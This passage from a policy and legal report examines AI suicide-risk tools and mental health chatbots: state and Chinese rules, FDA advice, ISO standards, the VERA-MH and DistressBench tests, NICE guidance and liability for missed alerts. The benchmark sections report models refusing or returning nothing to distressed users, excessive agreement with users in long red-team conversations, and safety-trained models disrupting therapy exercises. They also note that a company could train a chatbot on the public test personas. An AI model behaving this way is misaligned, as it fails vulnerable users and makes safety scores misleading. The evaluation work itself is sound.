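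Tobey and colleagues report that Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont also restrict mental health chatbots that present themselves as professionals. Rhode Island has a companion-chatbot law as well.

**Nevada's** law, in force since July 2025, is the only one of these that deals directly with schools. It bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. A scanner that assessed pupils and decided who needed help would be doing that work. One that only passed worrying messages to the counsellor might not be, though finding pupils in trouble is part of a counsellor's job.

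**Utah's** House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, permits mental health chatbots under certain conditions. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like those between a patient and a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. A disclaimer is therefore less useful than it is under US device law.

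The Utah law excludes software that only analyses what someone writes in order to connect them with a human therapist. The clinic's risk tool does roughly this, so a psychologist in Salt Lake City can probably use a tool that would be illegal in Chicago.

A supplier covered by the law may not sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information, with narrow exceptions such as when a health provider requests the information and the user consents. It must label advertisements in the chat, and may not use users' messages to decide which ones to show them. It must tell users that they are talking to AI before they first use the chatbot, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask.

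Utah also gives a supplier accused of practising therapy without a licence a defence if it has filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how users can report harmful conversations, and how the chatbot responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. The supplier must also keep records of the model, its training data and its testing.

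The policy requires the supplier to test, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. Few studies follow chatbot users long enough to count the harm they suffer, so the supplier will struggle to make this comparison with any precision.

### California's vetoed bill

California nearly joined Illinois. Senate Bill 903, which Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2026, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

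The bill would have stopped companies from marketing chatbots as therapists and limited what AI could do for human therapists. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a July version that restricted the use of AI to detect mental states, and to triage or screen patients without a licensed professional's approval. Patients would have had to consent to AI triage. The licensing boards would have enforced the rules against their own members, according to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026).

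Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored the bill. A healthcare workers' union also supported it. The union had complained to state regulators that Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, used an algorithm to triage mental health patients, and it worries that an employer will use a score to save on clinicians' time.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill. Its California director said it would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools when every county was short of behavioural health staff (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The state's Chamber of Commerce and groups representing hospitals and doctors also opposed it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *SB 903 (Padilla)*).

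Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad, citing the direct approval of routine screening decisions as an example. He invited further work on protecting professional judgment, as physician Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

The telehealth system described earlier shows why the breadth mattered. If each "no crisis" result from its filter had been a screening decision that needed approval, a professional would have had to approve more than 92,000 in a single month. Supporters could reply that the company's staff read the unflagged messages anyway, and that clinics should not be free to stop doing so.

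LegiScan still lists the veto as awaiting consideration. The bill passed each house with more than the two-thirds majority needed for an override, but the two-year session ended on 30 November 2026, so supporters have to introduce a new bill.

Newsom did sign a narrower measure, Assembly Bill 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgment when software informs care. AI may not independently perform work that the law reserves for licensed staff. The bill also brings healthcare chatbots under California's medical confidentiality rules. A psychologist in California can therefore use a clinic's risk tool, as long as its score doesn't replace the psychologist's own decision.

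### What California requires of chatbots

California already had a law that effectively requires some chatbots to judge users' mental states. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not those used only for tasks such as customer service.

A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must show a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website. To show the notice, the company must first recognise that a message expresses suicidal thoughts, so the law in effect requires a tool for detecting risk, although a simple one may do.

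From 1 July 2027, the company must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referral notices it issued in the previous calendar year, and describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The report may not contain personal information about users, and the office will publish the data.

The statute also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define the phrase. Hawaii's and California's laws both contain this wording, though Tobey and colleagues mention it only in Hawaii's. A clinician might think of the Columbia scale, which depends on asking the person questions. A chatbot company would more naturally use software that infers suicidal ideation from the conversation, and the filters many companies rely on are poor at judging severity.

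A company that asked every distressed user the Columbia questions would have a stronger claim to using an evidence-based method, but it would also be screening people for suicide risk, which the FDA's wellness policy doesn't cover. A company's safest approach is probably to test its detection software against clinicians' labels and keep the results.

Readers won't be able to tell from the published figures which companies are careful, because the law doesn't require companies to report how many people use each chatbot or how often the software is wrong. A company with a low alert threshold will report many notices, including some sent to novelists and worried friends, while a company that misses most suicidal users will report few.

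Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Campaigners for children wanted a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the products could foreseeably encourage harm such as self-injury. Newsom vetoed it in 2025 because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors using the chatbots. In StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*, an executive at the advocacy group Common Sense Media said the bill could have saved children's lives.

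In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of these chatbots. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### New York and the other states

New York's law came first, taking effect in November 2025. It prohibits providing an "AI companion" without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. The company must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a person. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law themselves.

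New York's definition is narrower than California's. To count as an AI companion, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that only answers what people ask may fall outside the definition. The company in the running example therefore needs to know how its chatbot behaves before it can tell whether the law applies.

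Tobey and colleagues compared twelve state laws in September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI, run procedures to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to help.

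The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, including general chatbots as well as companion bots. All the states except Hawaii exempt bots for business purposes or other narrow functions. Several states also require companies to look for other dangers, including violence towards others and eating disorders.

Requirements after the first referral also vary. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law is the most specific. If someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number, the chatbot must intervene further, and the company must design that intervention with "clinical best practices and expertise". None of these laws requires the company to connect the user directly to a person.

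Connecticut regulates which chatbots companies may offer more than how those chatbots respond. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to a minor if it can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. This rule resembles the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025.

The new duties may solve a legal problem for companies under Washington's My Health My Data Act, which requires consent to score users unless the score is necessary for a service they requested. Once state law bans companion chatbots that lack a suicide check, a company can argue much more convincingly that the check is a necessary part of the service. That argument covers the helpline notice but would not justify keeping the scores for other uses.

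### China's proposal for a human takeover

China has proposed the most demanding requirement to assess mental states. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Illinois, by contrast, forbids therapists to use AI for this kind of assessment.

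Under the draft, a provider that detects a threat to someone's life or health must respond with reassurance and point them to professional help. If a user explicitly says they intend suicide or self-harm, a person must take over the conversation, and the provider must try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors and elderly users would have to name such a contact when they register.

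A human takeover could help someone whom a helpline number would not, but it requires trained staff at all hours, and the draft did not specify their qualifications. If one user in 10,000 expressed such an intention on a given day, a service with ten million daily users would have to staff 1,000 conversations a day. Those staff would also see intimate messages that users thought no human would read.

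The regulator accepted comments on the draft until 25 January 2026. The adopted rules may differ from the draft, so providers should check them, particularly on the takeover duty.

### A judgment that therapists may not delegate

The two groups of laws treat the same act differently. New York requires companion chatbot companies to have software that detects when a user says they want to die, but Illinois bars psychologists from using software to detect the same statement in a client's message. On a plain reading, Illinois therapists could not use Talkspace's alert system.

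There is a reason to treat chatbots and therapy differently. No human reads the messages sent to a chatbot, so detection software adds a safeguard, and an alert usually leads only to the user being given a crisis line's number. A patient who writes to a therapist expects the therapist to read the message, and software could give a clinic an excuse for not having the therapist read it. Supporters of the therapy laws also point out that suicide risk is hard even for professionals to judge, and that a score that looks certain may lead them to stop judging for themselves.

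But patients' messages aren't always read promptly. At the telehealth company, patients waited hours for a crisis specialist before software began sorting the messages. Staff still read every message. Illinois forbids therapists to use software this way, and also forbids the dangerous practice of leaving messages with low scores unread. A ban on letting a score delay or replace a professional's reading would address the danger and still let therapists use alerts.

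Some critics of the companion-chatbot laws find the duties too weak, because a company can comply by showing a crisis hotline number that the user already knows and then continuing the conversation. Others worry that a company penalized for missed cases but not for false alarms will set a low threshold for flagging users, and will score everyone's messages to find the few who need help. People who see the hotline banner whenever they mention sadness may learn to ignore it.

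The first complaint seems stronger for someone in an acute crisis, and Oregon's escalation rule is a reasonable answer to it. The second matters less while the response is only a banner, but it would matter much more if states required companies to notify relatives or the police.

A company that operates in many states will probably build one detection system to the strictest standard and use it everywhere. Its chatbots would then check messages from people in Illinois for suicidal thoughts, even though no companion-chatbot law there requires it. Messages those people send to a psychologist would go unchecked until someone opened them.

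### Can the federal government override these laws?

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on AI therapy or companion chatbots. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then called for withholding federal funds from states with "overly burdensome" rules, PYMNTS reported.

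In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told officials to draft a proposal for a national law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so companies must obey the state laws unless Congress or a court intervenes. The order exempted child-safety laws from the planned override, which would protect much of what states require for minors, but it did not exempt protections for adults, such as the Illinois ban.

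The administration still prefers voluntary commitments. On 30 September 2026, the day of the SB 903 veto, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale.

Existing federal device law could also override some state rules. States may not impose requirements on a medical device that differ from the federal ones, and this limit applies most strongly to high-risk devices with premarket approval. If the FDA gave a suicide-risk tool premarket approval, its developer might argue that Illinois could no longer forbid therapists to use it. The argument would probably fail, because Illinois regulates what therapists do, not how the device works, and states have long controlled professional practice. No developer can test the argument yet, because the FDA has not authorised any such tool.

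## What standards can a risk tool be tested against?

No published standard sets a pass mark for a risk tool. A developer can follow standards for managing risk, building software and organising its AI work, and a chatbot company can run open tests of how its product replies to someone in crisis. None of these standards or tests measures how many crises a tool misses in real messages.

US and EU device laws require a developer to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, but leave most of the method to standards. In the EU, a developer that follows a standard the European Commission has listed for the purpose is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Marcelo Trevino points out in a trade article that the European rules give too little guidance on the steps of risk management. State chatbot laws are vaguer still. California, for example, requires "evidence-based methods"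 for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't define them.

### Three standards for developers

ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, including software. The developer identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after sale. ISO (2019) requires the developer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Two developers can therefore both follow the standard but accept very different numbers of missed crises.

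IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how a developer designs, tests, releases and maintains medical software. The highest of its three safety classes requires the most documentation and is for software that could contribute to a death or serious injury. The clinic's tool belongs in that class unless a safeguard outside the software, such as staff who read every message, makes the risk acceptable. If the tool runs on another company's language model, the developer must also specify what it needs from the model and check the supplier's published list of faults. That list is unlikely to include the suicidal messages the model misreads.

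ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, not products. It requires them to assign responsibility for their AI systems, assess the systems' effects on people and audit their own work. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can seek a certificate, so both the developer and the school could hold one. The certificate is evidence of orderly management but does not establish that a tool is accurate.

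A developer could meet all three standards and still sell a tool that misses half of all crises, as long as the developer documented the miss rate and judged it acceptable.

ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning (ISO, 2026). According to the British edition, BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, the guidance covers training data, bias, continuous learning and model drift (a change in a model's performance over time), but excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. It would apply to the telehealth company's old logistic regression classifier, but not to a language model that reads the same messages and fails in less predictable ways.

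### One hazard: a missed crisis

FDA staff named missed crises as a hazard that developers should manage under ISO 14971, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

The hazard is a score that is too low. Possible causes include wording missing from the first filter, new slang, a language the model handles badly, and a threshold that is too high. A low score becomes dangerous when a patient in crisis waits because of it, and the harm is an injury or death that a prompt reply would have prevented. The severity is as high as it can be, and better software won't lower it, so the developer has to reduce the probability.

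That probability has two parts: how often a patient in crisis is left waiting, and how often the wait ends in harm. The first part is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose that the clinic receives 200 crisis messages a month and the tool has a sensitivity of 80%:

| Arrangement | Answered in minutes | Answered after hours | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Tool, and staff still read everything | 160 | 40 | 0 |
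| Tool, and staff read only alerts | 160 | 0 | 40 |

The second part is much harder because nobody has good data on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay of hours leads to serious harm in one crisis in 1,000, and that an unread message leads to it in one in 100. The clinic would then have 2.4 cases of serious harm a year without the tool, about 0.5 with the tool if staff still read every message, and 4.8 if they read only the alerts.

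The tool can thus make the clinic safer or more dangerous. Relying on alerts alone is worse than having no tool if an unread message is more than 1 / (1 − s) times as dangerous as a late reply, where s is the tool's sensitivity. This threshold is 5 times at 80% sensitivity and 20 times at 95%.

ISO 14971 ranks risk controls, with safer design first, protective measures second, and warnings or training last. The developer could lower the threshold for flagging messages or add a second model, then require staff to read unflagged messages within a day, and finally state the miss rate in the instructions. The developer must also check whether a control creates new risks, such as the extra false alarms from a lower threshold.

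Some risk will remain. The developer compares it with the criteria it set at the start and with the benefit of faster replies. It revises its estimate of the risk as clinics report missed cases, though some of these will never be discovered.

### VERA-MH, a test for chatbots

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The name is short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health. Spring Health, a company that sells mental health services to employers, released the first version in October 2025.

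One language model plays a user and talks with the chatbot, and another judges the finished conversation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 100 simulated users, or personas. Clinicians set the mix at 30 personas with high suicide risk, 30 with medium, 30 with low and 10 with none. The personas also differ in age, gender, money worries, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and willingness to talk about them. The recommended test has two conversations per persona, each with up to 30 turns, and costs about $220 per chatbot.

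The judge rates each conversation on five points:

- Does the chatbot detect signs of suicide risk?
- Does it ask clear questions about that risk?
- Does it guide the user to human help?
- Is its style supportive, without endorsing harmful ideas?
- Does it keep to the limits of an AI, for example by not diagnosing the user?

Each point gets one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The judge answers up to 35 short questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. The first failure it finds determines the rating for that point. A developer can therefore see which failure led to the rating, but not whether there were others.

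*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports poor early results. The judge matched clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the point, and tended to be more lenient. Clinicians also disagreed with each other. The team then rewrote the rubric and trained the raters.

The main validation study in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used ten personas to simulate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six licensed clinicians rated the conversations, three to each, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

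The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. The judge, GPT-4o, had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating, and three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. This is good agreement for such a subjective task. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so they often disagreed about whether a reply was safe at all.

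Depending on the model, the judges also missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that clinicians had placed in the most harmful category. A chatbot company that relied on one judge could overlook roughly one serious failure in five.

The chatbots did worst at asking about risk. In half of the conversations, the judge found high potential for harm because the chatbot never established whether the user was suicidal or in immediate danger.

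### What VERA-MH leaves out

The simulated users are the weakest part. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication at an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their openness about suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. This matters because people who only hint at such thoughts are the hardest to recognise. Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulation to make users less repetitive, and the newer version needs its own validation.

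VERA-MH is available only in English, and its personas mostly reflect life in the United States. The first set included nobody under 18. Since the personas are public, a company could train its chatbot to do well on them, or run the test several times and publish the best result. Spring Health employed all the researchers and all the clinicians, so outside raters might agree less.

The most important limit of VERA-MH here is that it scores only the chatbot's text and ignores pop-ups and any human who steps in. If the chatbot company in the running example uses a separate risk tool to show a helpline banner, the test leaves out that tool. It can't assess the clinic's or the school's tool either, because neither is a chatbot. Belli and colleagues also warn against using the detection rating alone as a measure of accuracy.

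Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) encourages employers and policymakers to require the VERA-MH test. Bentley and colleagues more cautiously say that nobody should treat it as a comprehensive certification. Their position fits the evidence better because the test doesn't cover the banner, the alerts or the staff. A poor result is still a good reason to delay a chatbot's release.

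### Other clinical tests

Researchers have published several similar tests since 2025, and they measure different things. The largest, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), comes from the data company Scale AI and uses 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote everything the user says. Each conversation has its own checklist of criteria, weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. A reply that meets criteria weighted 20 and 10 but misses another weighted 10 scores 30 out of 40, or 75%.

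The best of 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. The models were good at avoiding harmful content and moralising but much weaker at calming a situation down. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply still lacked at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians wanted.

The problem is smaller than that figure suggests. When the researchers examined 200 of these conversations, 94.5% contained some route to human help, though in some cases the final reply no longer mentioned it. Longer replies also scored higher, and adjusting for length moved the top model from first to seventh. Every checklist included a disclaimer that the chatbot is no substitute for professional care, or something similar, because the program that drafted them always added one.

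A model available through a commercial service returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning suicide. If a test of a risk tool counted every refusal as safe, it would score such empty responses as safe too.

Most DistressBench conversations have three user messages or fewer. In a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, testers tried to provoke failures in one model. Eighteen contained at least one failure, most often excessive agreement with the user. A chatbot that passes a short test may still be unsafe in long conversations.

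*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses simulated 20-turn conversations. A judge places each user message on a five-step scale, from no risk to suicidal action, and then decides whether the chatbot recognised, partly recognised or missed the risk. This comes closer to testing a risk score than VERA-MH does. The overall result is "green" if the judge finds no harmful behaviour, even if the help was inadequate. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) rates replies on a simpler scale, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (appropriate).

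These tests generally reward a chatbot for offering crisis resources, which can be a mistake during treatment. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on exercises from two established therapies, including prolonged exposure, in which a patient deliberately revisits a traumatic memory. The models often interrupted this exercise to calm the patient or add a crisis number. In the most severe cases, three of the four models' scores for appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1, although their replies still sounded sympathetic. Suhas and colleagues propose testing five things separately: fidelity to the therapy, invented facts, consistency, crisis safety, and performance across demographic groups.

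| Test | Where the messages come from | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | A language model playing 100 personas | Five aspects of a whole conversation |
| DistressBench | Clinicians | Share of weighted criteria that the final reply meets |
| *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* | A language model, over 20 turns | Recognition of risk, and harmful or protective behaviour |
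| Suhas and colleagues | Prepared therapy exercises | Whether the model follows the treatment |

Better simulations may help. *SimAI* (2026) bases each simulated patient on a network linking thoughts, emotions, behaviour and bodily sensations, so that a remark activates only the parts it would plausibly trigger. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated them more authentic than those from the comparison systems. But professionals know how patients talk to them, and people may write to a chatbot quite differently.

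### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. Its advice doesn't bind the agency. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product the committee considered, a prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression who are not in therapy. A risk tool is a different product, but much of the advice also applies to it.

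The committee wanted trials before sale that used a stronger comparison than a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no help, so almost any attention can look effective by comparison. The equivalent for the clinic's tool would be a comparison with staff who read messages in order of arrival, or with a simple word list.

Members also wanted trials to exclude as few patients as possible and to measure more than depression questionnaire scores. They asked for functional outcomes, such as how well someone copes with work and daily life, and for the rate of false negatives in safety events, the figure a risk tool's buyer needs most. Testing should start under clinicians' supervision, which should then be relaxed in steps.

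**After sale**, the committee wanted developers to watch for drift and overuse, and to give clinicians and patients a clear way to report harm. It also warned that a product's use could gradually spread beyond its stated purpose, as would happen if managers began using the clinic tool's scores to decide who gets an appointment.

Members wanted the label to state that the product is AI, its purpose and limits, who may prescribe it, what happens in a crisis, how it uses data, and what it costs, and to warn about overuse. They also wanted it to give the source of the data behind the product's evidence, and several thought it should name the underlying language model.

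The committee thought a riskier version, sold over the counter to people with a diagnosis, might be possible for mild depression, given strong evidence. Members worried much more about a product that diagnosed and treated depression without a clinician, partly because they thought current AI could not reliably detect suicidality. They ranked a product that diagnosed and treated several conditions this way as the riskiest.

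The committee saw substantially greater risk for patients aged 21 or under, even with a prescription. It asked for large paediatric trials, involvement of child specialists and continuous oversight by clinicians, and was very uncomfortable with over-the-counter use. The school's scanner has young users and little clinical supervision, but the FDA may never review it.

### Proposed labels and safeguards

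Craven (2025), in *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*, reports that the American Psychiatric Association asked the FDA to require a standard label for all AI tools. The label would list the model's identifier, intended use, validation studies, training data, limits and warnings, privacy and security details, and a contact. At the same meeting, the American Psychological Association asked for a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those for which it has chosen not to enforce its rules.

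Naming the exact model would be useful, because developers replace language models often and results for one version may be weak evidence about the next. For a risk tool, I would also report what counted as "risk" in the validation study and how common it was in the sample. Without those facts, a clinic can't work out how many alerts will be right.

Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health* summarises safeguards that researchers in Dresden have proposed for general chatbots and AI characters. Chatbots should state that they are not approved mental health tools, avoid posing as therapists, keep to basic non-medical information, and recognise when someone needs professional help. Companies should verify users' ages and assess risks before launch, and anyone should be able to check a chatbot with simple open tools. The researchers want chatbots that provide therapy-like functions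 to be regulated as medical devices.

They also suggest a "Guardian Angel", an independent AI that would follow a user's conversations and warn of dangerous patterns. Independence is an advantage because a company has reasons not to interrupt a paying user. But the guardian would itself be a risk tool, reading everything over a long period, so it would need the same proof of accuracy and the same legal permission as any other.

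### Real messages and the privacy problem

The largest gap in these standards and tests is the lack of validation on real private messages. Messages from simulated users contain only what clinicians or language models imagine people would write. Some real users write in private codes, as one user of the chatbot Ash did, and most are writing about something other than psychiatric risk.

Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash and six general models scored close to 100% on two published safety tests, so the tests could no longer be used to compare them. Only the audit of real conversations uncovered the cases that Ash's safety classifier had missed.

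The audit also shows how much work real validation takes. Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in about 1% of a random sample, so they would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find 100 with such content. If two clinicians each spent five minutes on every conversation, that would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Reading only the conversations a model flags takes much less time, but clinicians then never see the ones it missed. In the first half of their audit, Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians every conversation that the model had flagged at least once in four readings and that Ash's safety classifier had missed. There were soon more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so the researchers raised the threshold.

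Privacy also makes testing harder. The audit covered only users who had agreed to share data for research, and they may differ from those who refused. The researchers have not published the transcripts because they contain sensitive disclosures, so outsiders can't check the labels or test another tool on the same conversations. To test whether a tool predicts suicide attempts, researchers would also need to link each person's messages to their later medical records, which would make the data even more sensitive.

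One way round this is for an independent tester to run the tool inside a clinic's own system, have the clinic's staff label a random sample of messages, and publish only the totals. The clinic already has permission to read what its patients send. A chatbot company or a school would find it harder to justify having people read thousands of mostly harmless conversations to find what its software had missed.

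A risk tool can also be tested in a clinical trial. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the FDA's advisers that during the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, a classifier looked for crises while staff reviewed every message. This lets researchers count the crises the classifier misses and still help the people in crisis. But the participants have agreed to take part in a study, and people who know that someone is reading may write less freely than they would in private.

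## Who must act on an alert, and who answers when the tool is wrong?

At a clinic, a professional who receives an alert must respond with reasonable care, and the clinic must make sure someone is available to receive it. The law is much less settled for chatbot companies, and families and state governments are now asking US courts to decide what duties those companies have to a user in crisis. When software fails, the organisation that deployed it has usually borne the loss, but new EU rules will make it easier to sue developers.

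### England's advice against risk scores

Many risk tools produce the kind of score that clinicians in England are advised not to use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) gives this advice in *Self-harm* (2022), its guideline on caring for people who have harmed themselves. It advises staff not to use tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Staff should ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

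NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends this advice to all mental health practitioners in England and calls sorting people by risk "unacceptable". One reason is that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. Another is that five of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day are in contact with mental health services, and staff had assessed four of those five as at low or no risk at their last contact.

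That last figure could arise even if the ratings are informative. Suppose staff rate 500 of 10,000 patients as high risk. If 1% of the high-risk patients and 0.2% of the others die by suicide, there are 5 deaths in the high-risk group and 19 in the rest. The high-risk patients die by suicide at five times the rate of the others, yet 79% of the deaths are among patients rated low. The figure is still a strong reason not to withhold help from someone with a low rating.

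The evidence behind the guideline is also thin. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, point out that NICE's review of risk assessment included only two studies, both comparing how well different kinds of staff predicted repeated self-harm. The committee relied mainly on its own experience and saw no need to recommend further research. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also criticise NHS England for applying the advice to all mental health patients without a new review. Fazel helped develop some of the prediction models the paper discusses, but the objection is fair.

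This doesn't mean clinics should start using scores. Seyedsalehi and Fazel themselves oppose introducing prediction tools before researchers have tested them on new patients and measured their effect on care. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found too little evidence to change existing guidelines.

If the clinic in the running example is in England, its safest course is to use the model only to sort messages. Moving a worrying message to the top of the inbox arguably doesn't predict anything or deny anyone treatment. That argument fails if staff never read messages with low scores, because the score then determines who gets help. The clinic could also show the nurse the worrying passage without a score, and keep labels such as "high risk" out of the patient's record. NHS England wants record systems to stop using such labels, and suggests that colleagues state their concern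 and its urgency, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today".

NHS England calls it a myth that a formal risk rating protects clinicians if a patient dies. It also notes that coroners must write a report when they find a practice that could lead to future deaths, and that ignoring NHS England's guidance may be such a practice.

### What a clinic, a school and a chatbot company owe

Anyone suing over a missed crisis usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant owed the person a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Clinicians owe this duty to their patients. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians also accept enforceable legal limits on when and how to act, which AI systems do not.

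The "duty to protect" in US law comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows of such a danger, or should know, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Other states have adopted, narrowed or rejected the rule. The rule matters for tools that also flag threats to other people, as the telehealth company's did.

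When the danger is to the patient, ordinary malpractice law applies. A US court asks whether the clinician did what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. An English court asks whether a responsible body of professionals would have done the same, and whether their reasoning is logical. NICE guidelines don't bind clinicians, but a clinic that departs from one should be able to explain why.

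Neither standard requires the same response to every alert. A nurse may phone the patient, bring forward an appointment, call an ambulance, or record why the message was harmless. Calling the police each time would be a poor way to avoid liability. People with experience of crisis told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can be dangerous for minority groups who face more police violence, and that fear of being held in hospital keeps some people from calling helplines.

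NHS England says that when someone's life is at immediate risk, the duty to share information overrides confidentiality, and that practitioners should discuss this with the person first if they can. When there is no such risk, adults normally decide whether to involve their family.

A school may also have a duty to act. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors must make reasonable efforts to prevent a pupil's suicide once they know she has said she intends it. In that case, a girl's friends had told two counsellors of her intent, but the counsellors accepted her denial and did not inform her parents. An alert from a scanner could give a school the same knowledge. Courts in some other states have been less willing to impose this duty, and immunity laws protect many public schools from such claims.

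A chatbot company can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the parents of a man who died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide. A disclaimer that the chatbot does not provide therapy, which helps keep it outside device law, would also help the company here. A family could reply that a company that scores every message has built a system for detecting suicidal people, which the pastors did not have.

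### An alert in the night

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic at 11.40 pm. The tool flags the message within a minute, but a nurse opens the alert at 8.10 the next morning, after the patient has come to harm.

The nurse was off duty and has probably done nothing wrong. The family's claim would be against the clinic, and the tool strengthens it in one respect. Nobody would otherwise have known about the message until morning, but the clinic's own system identified a possible emergency eight and a half hours earlier and recorded the time.

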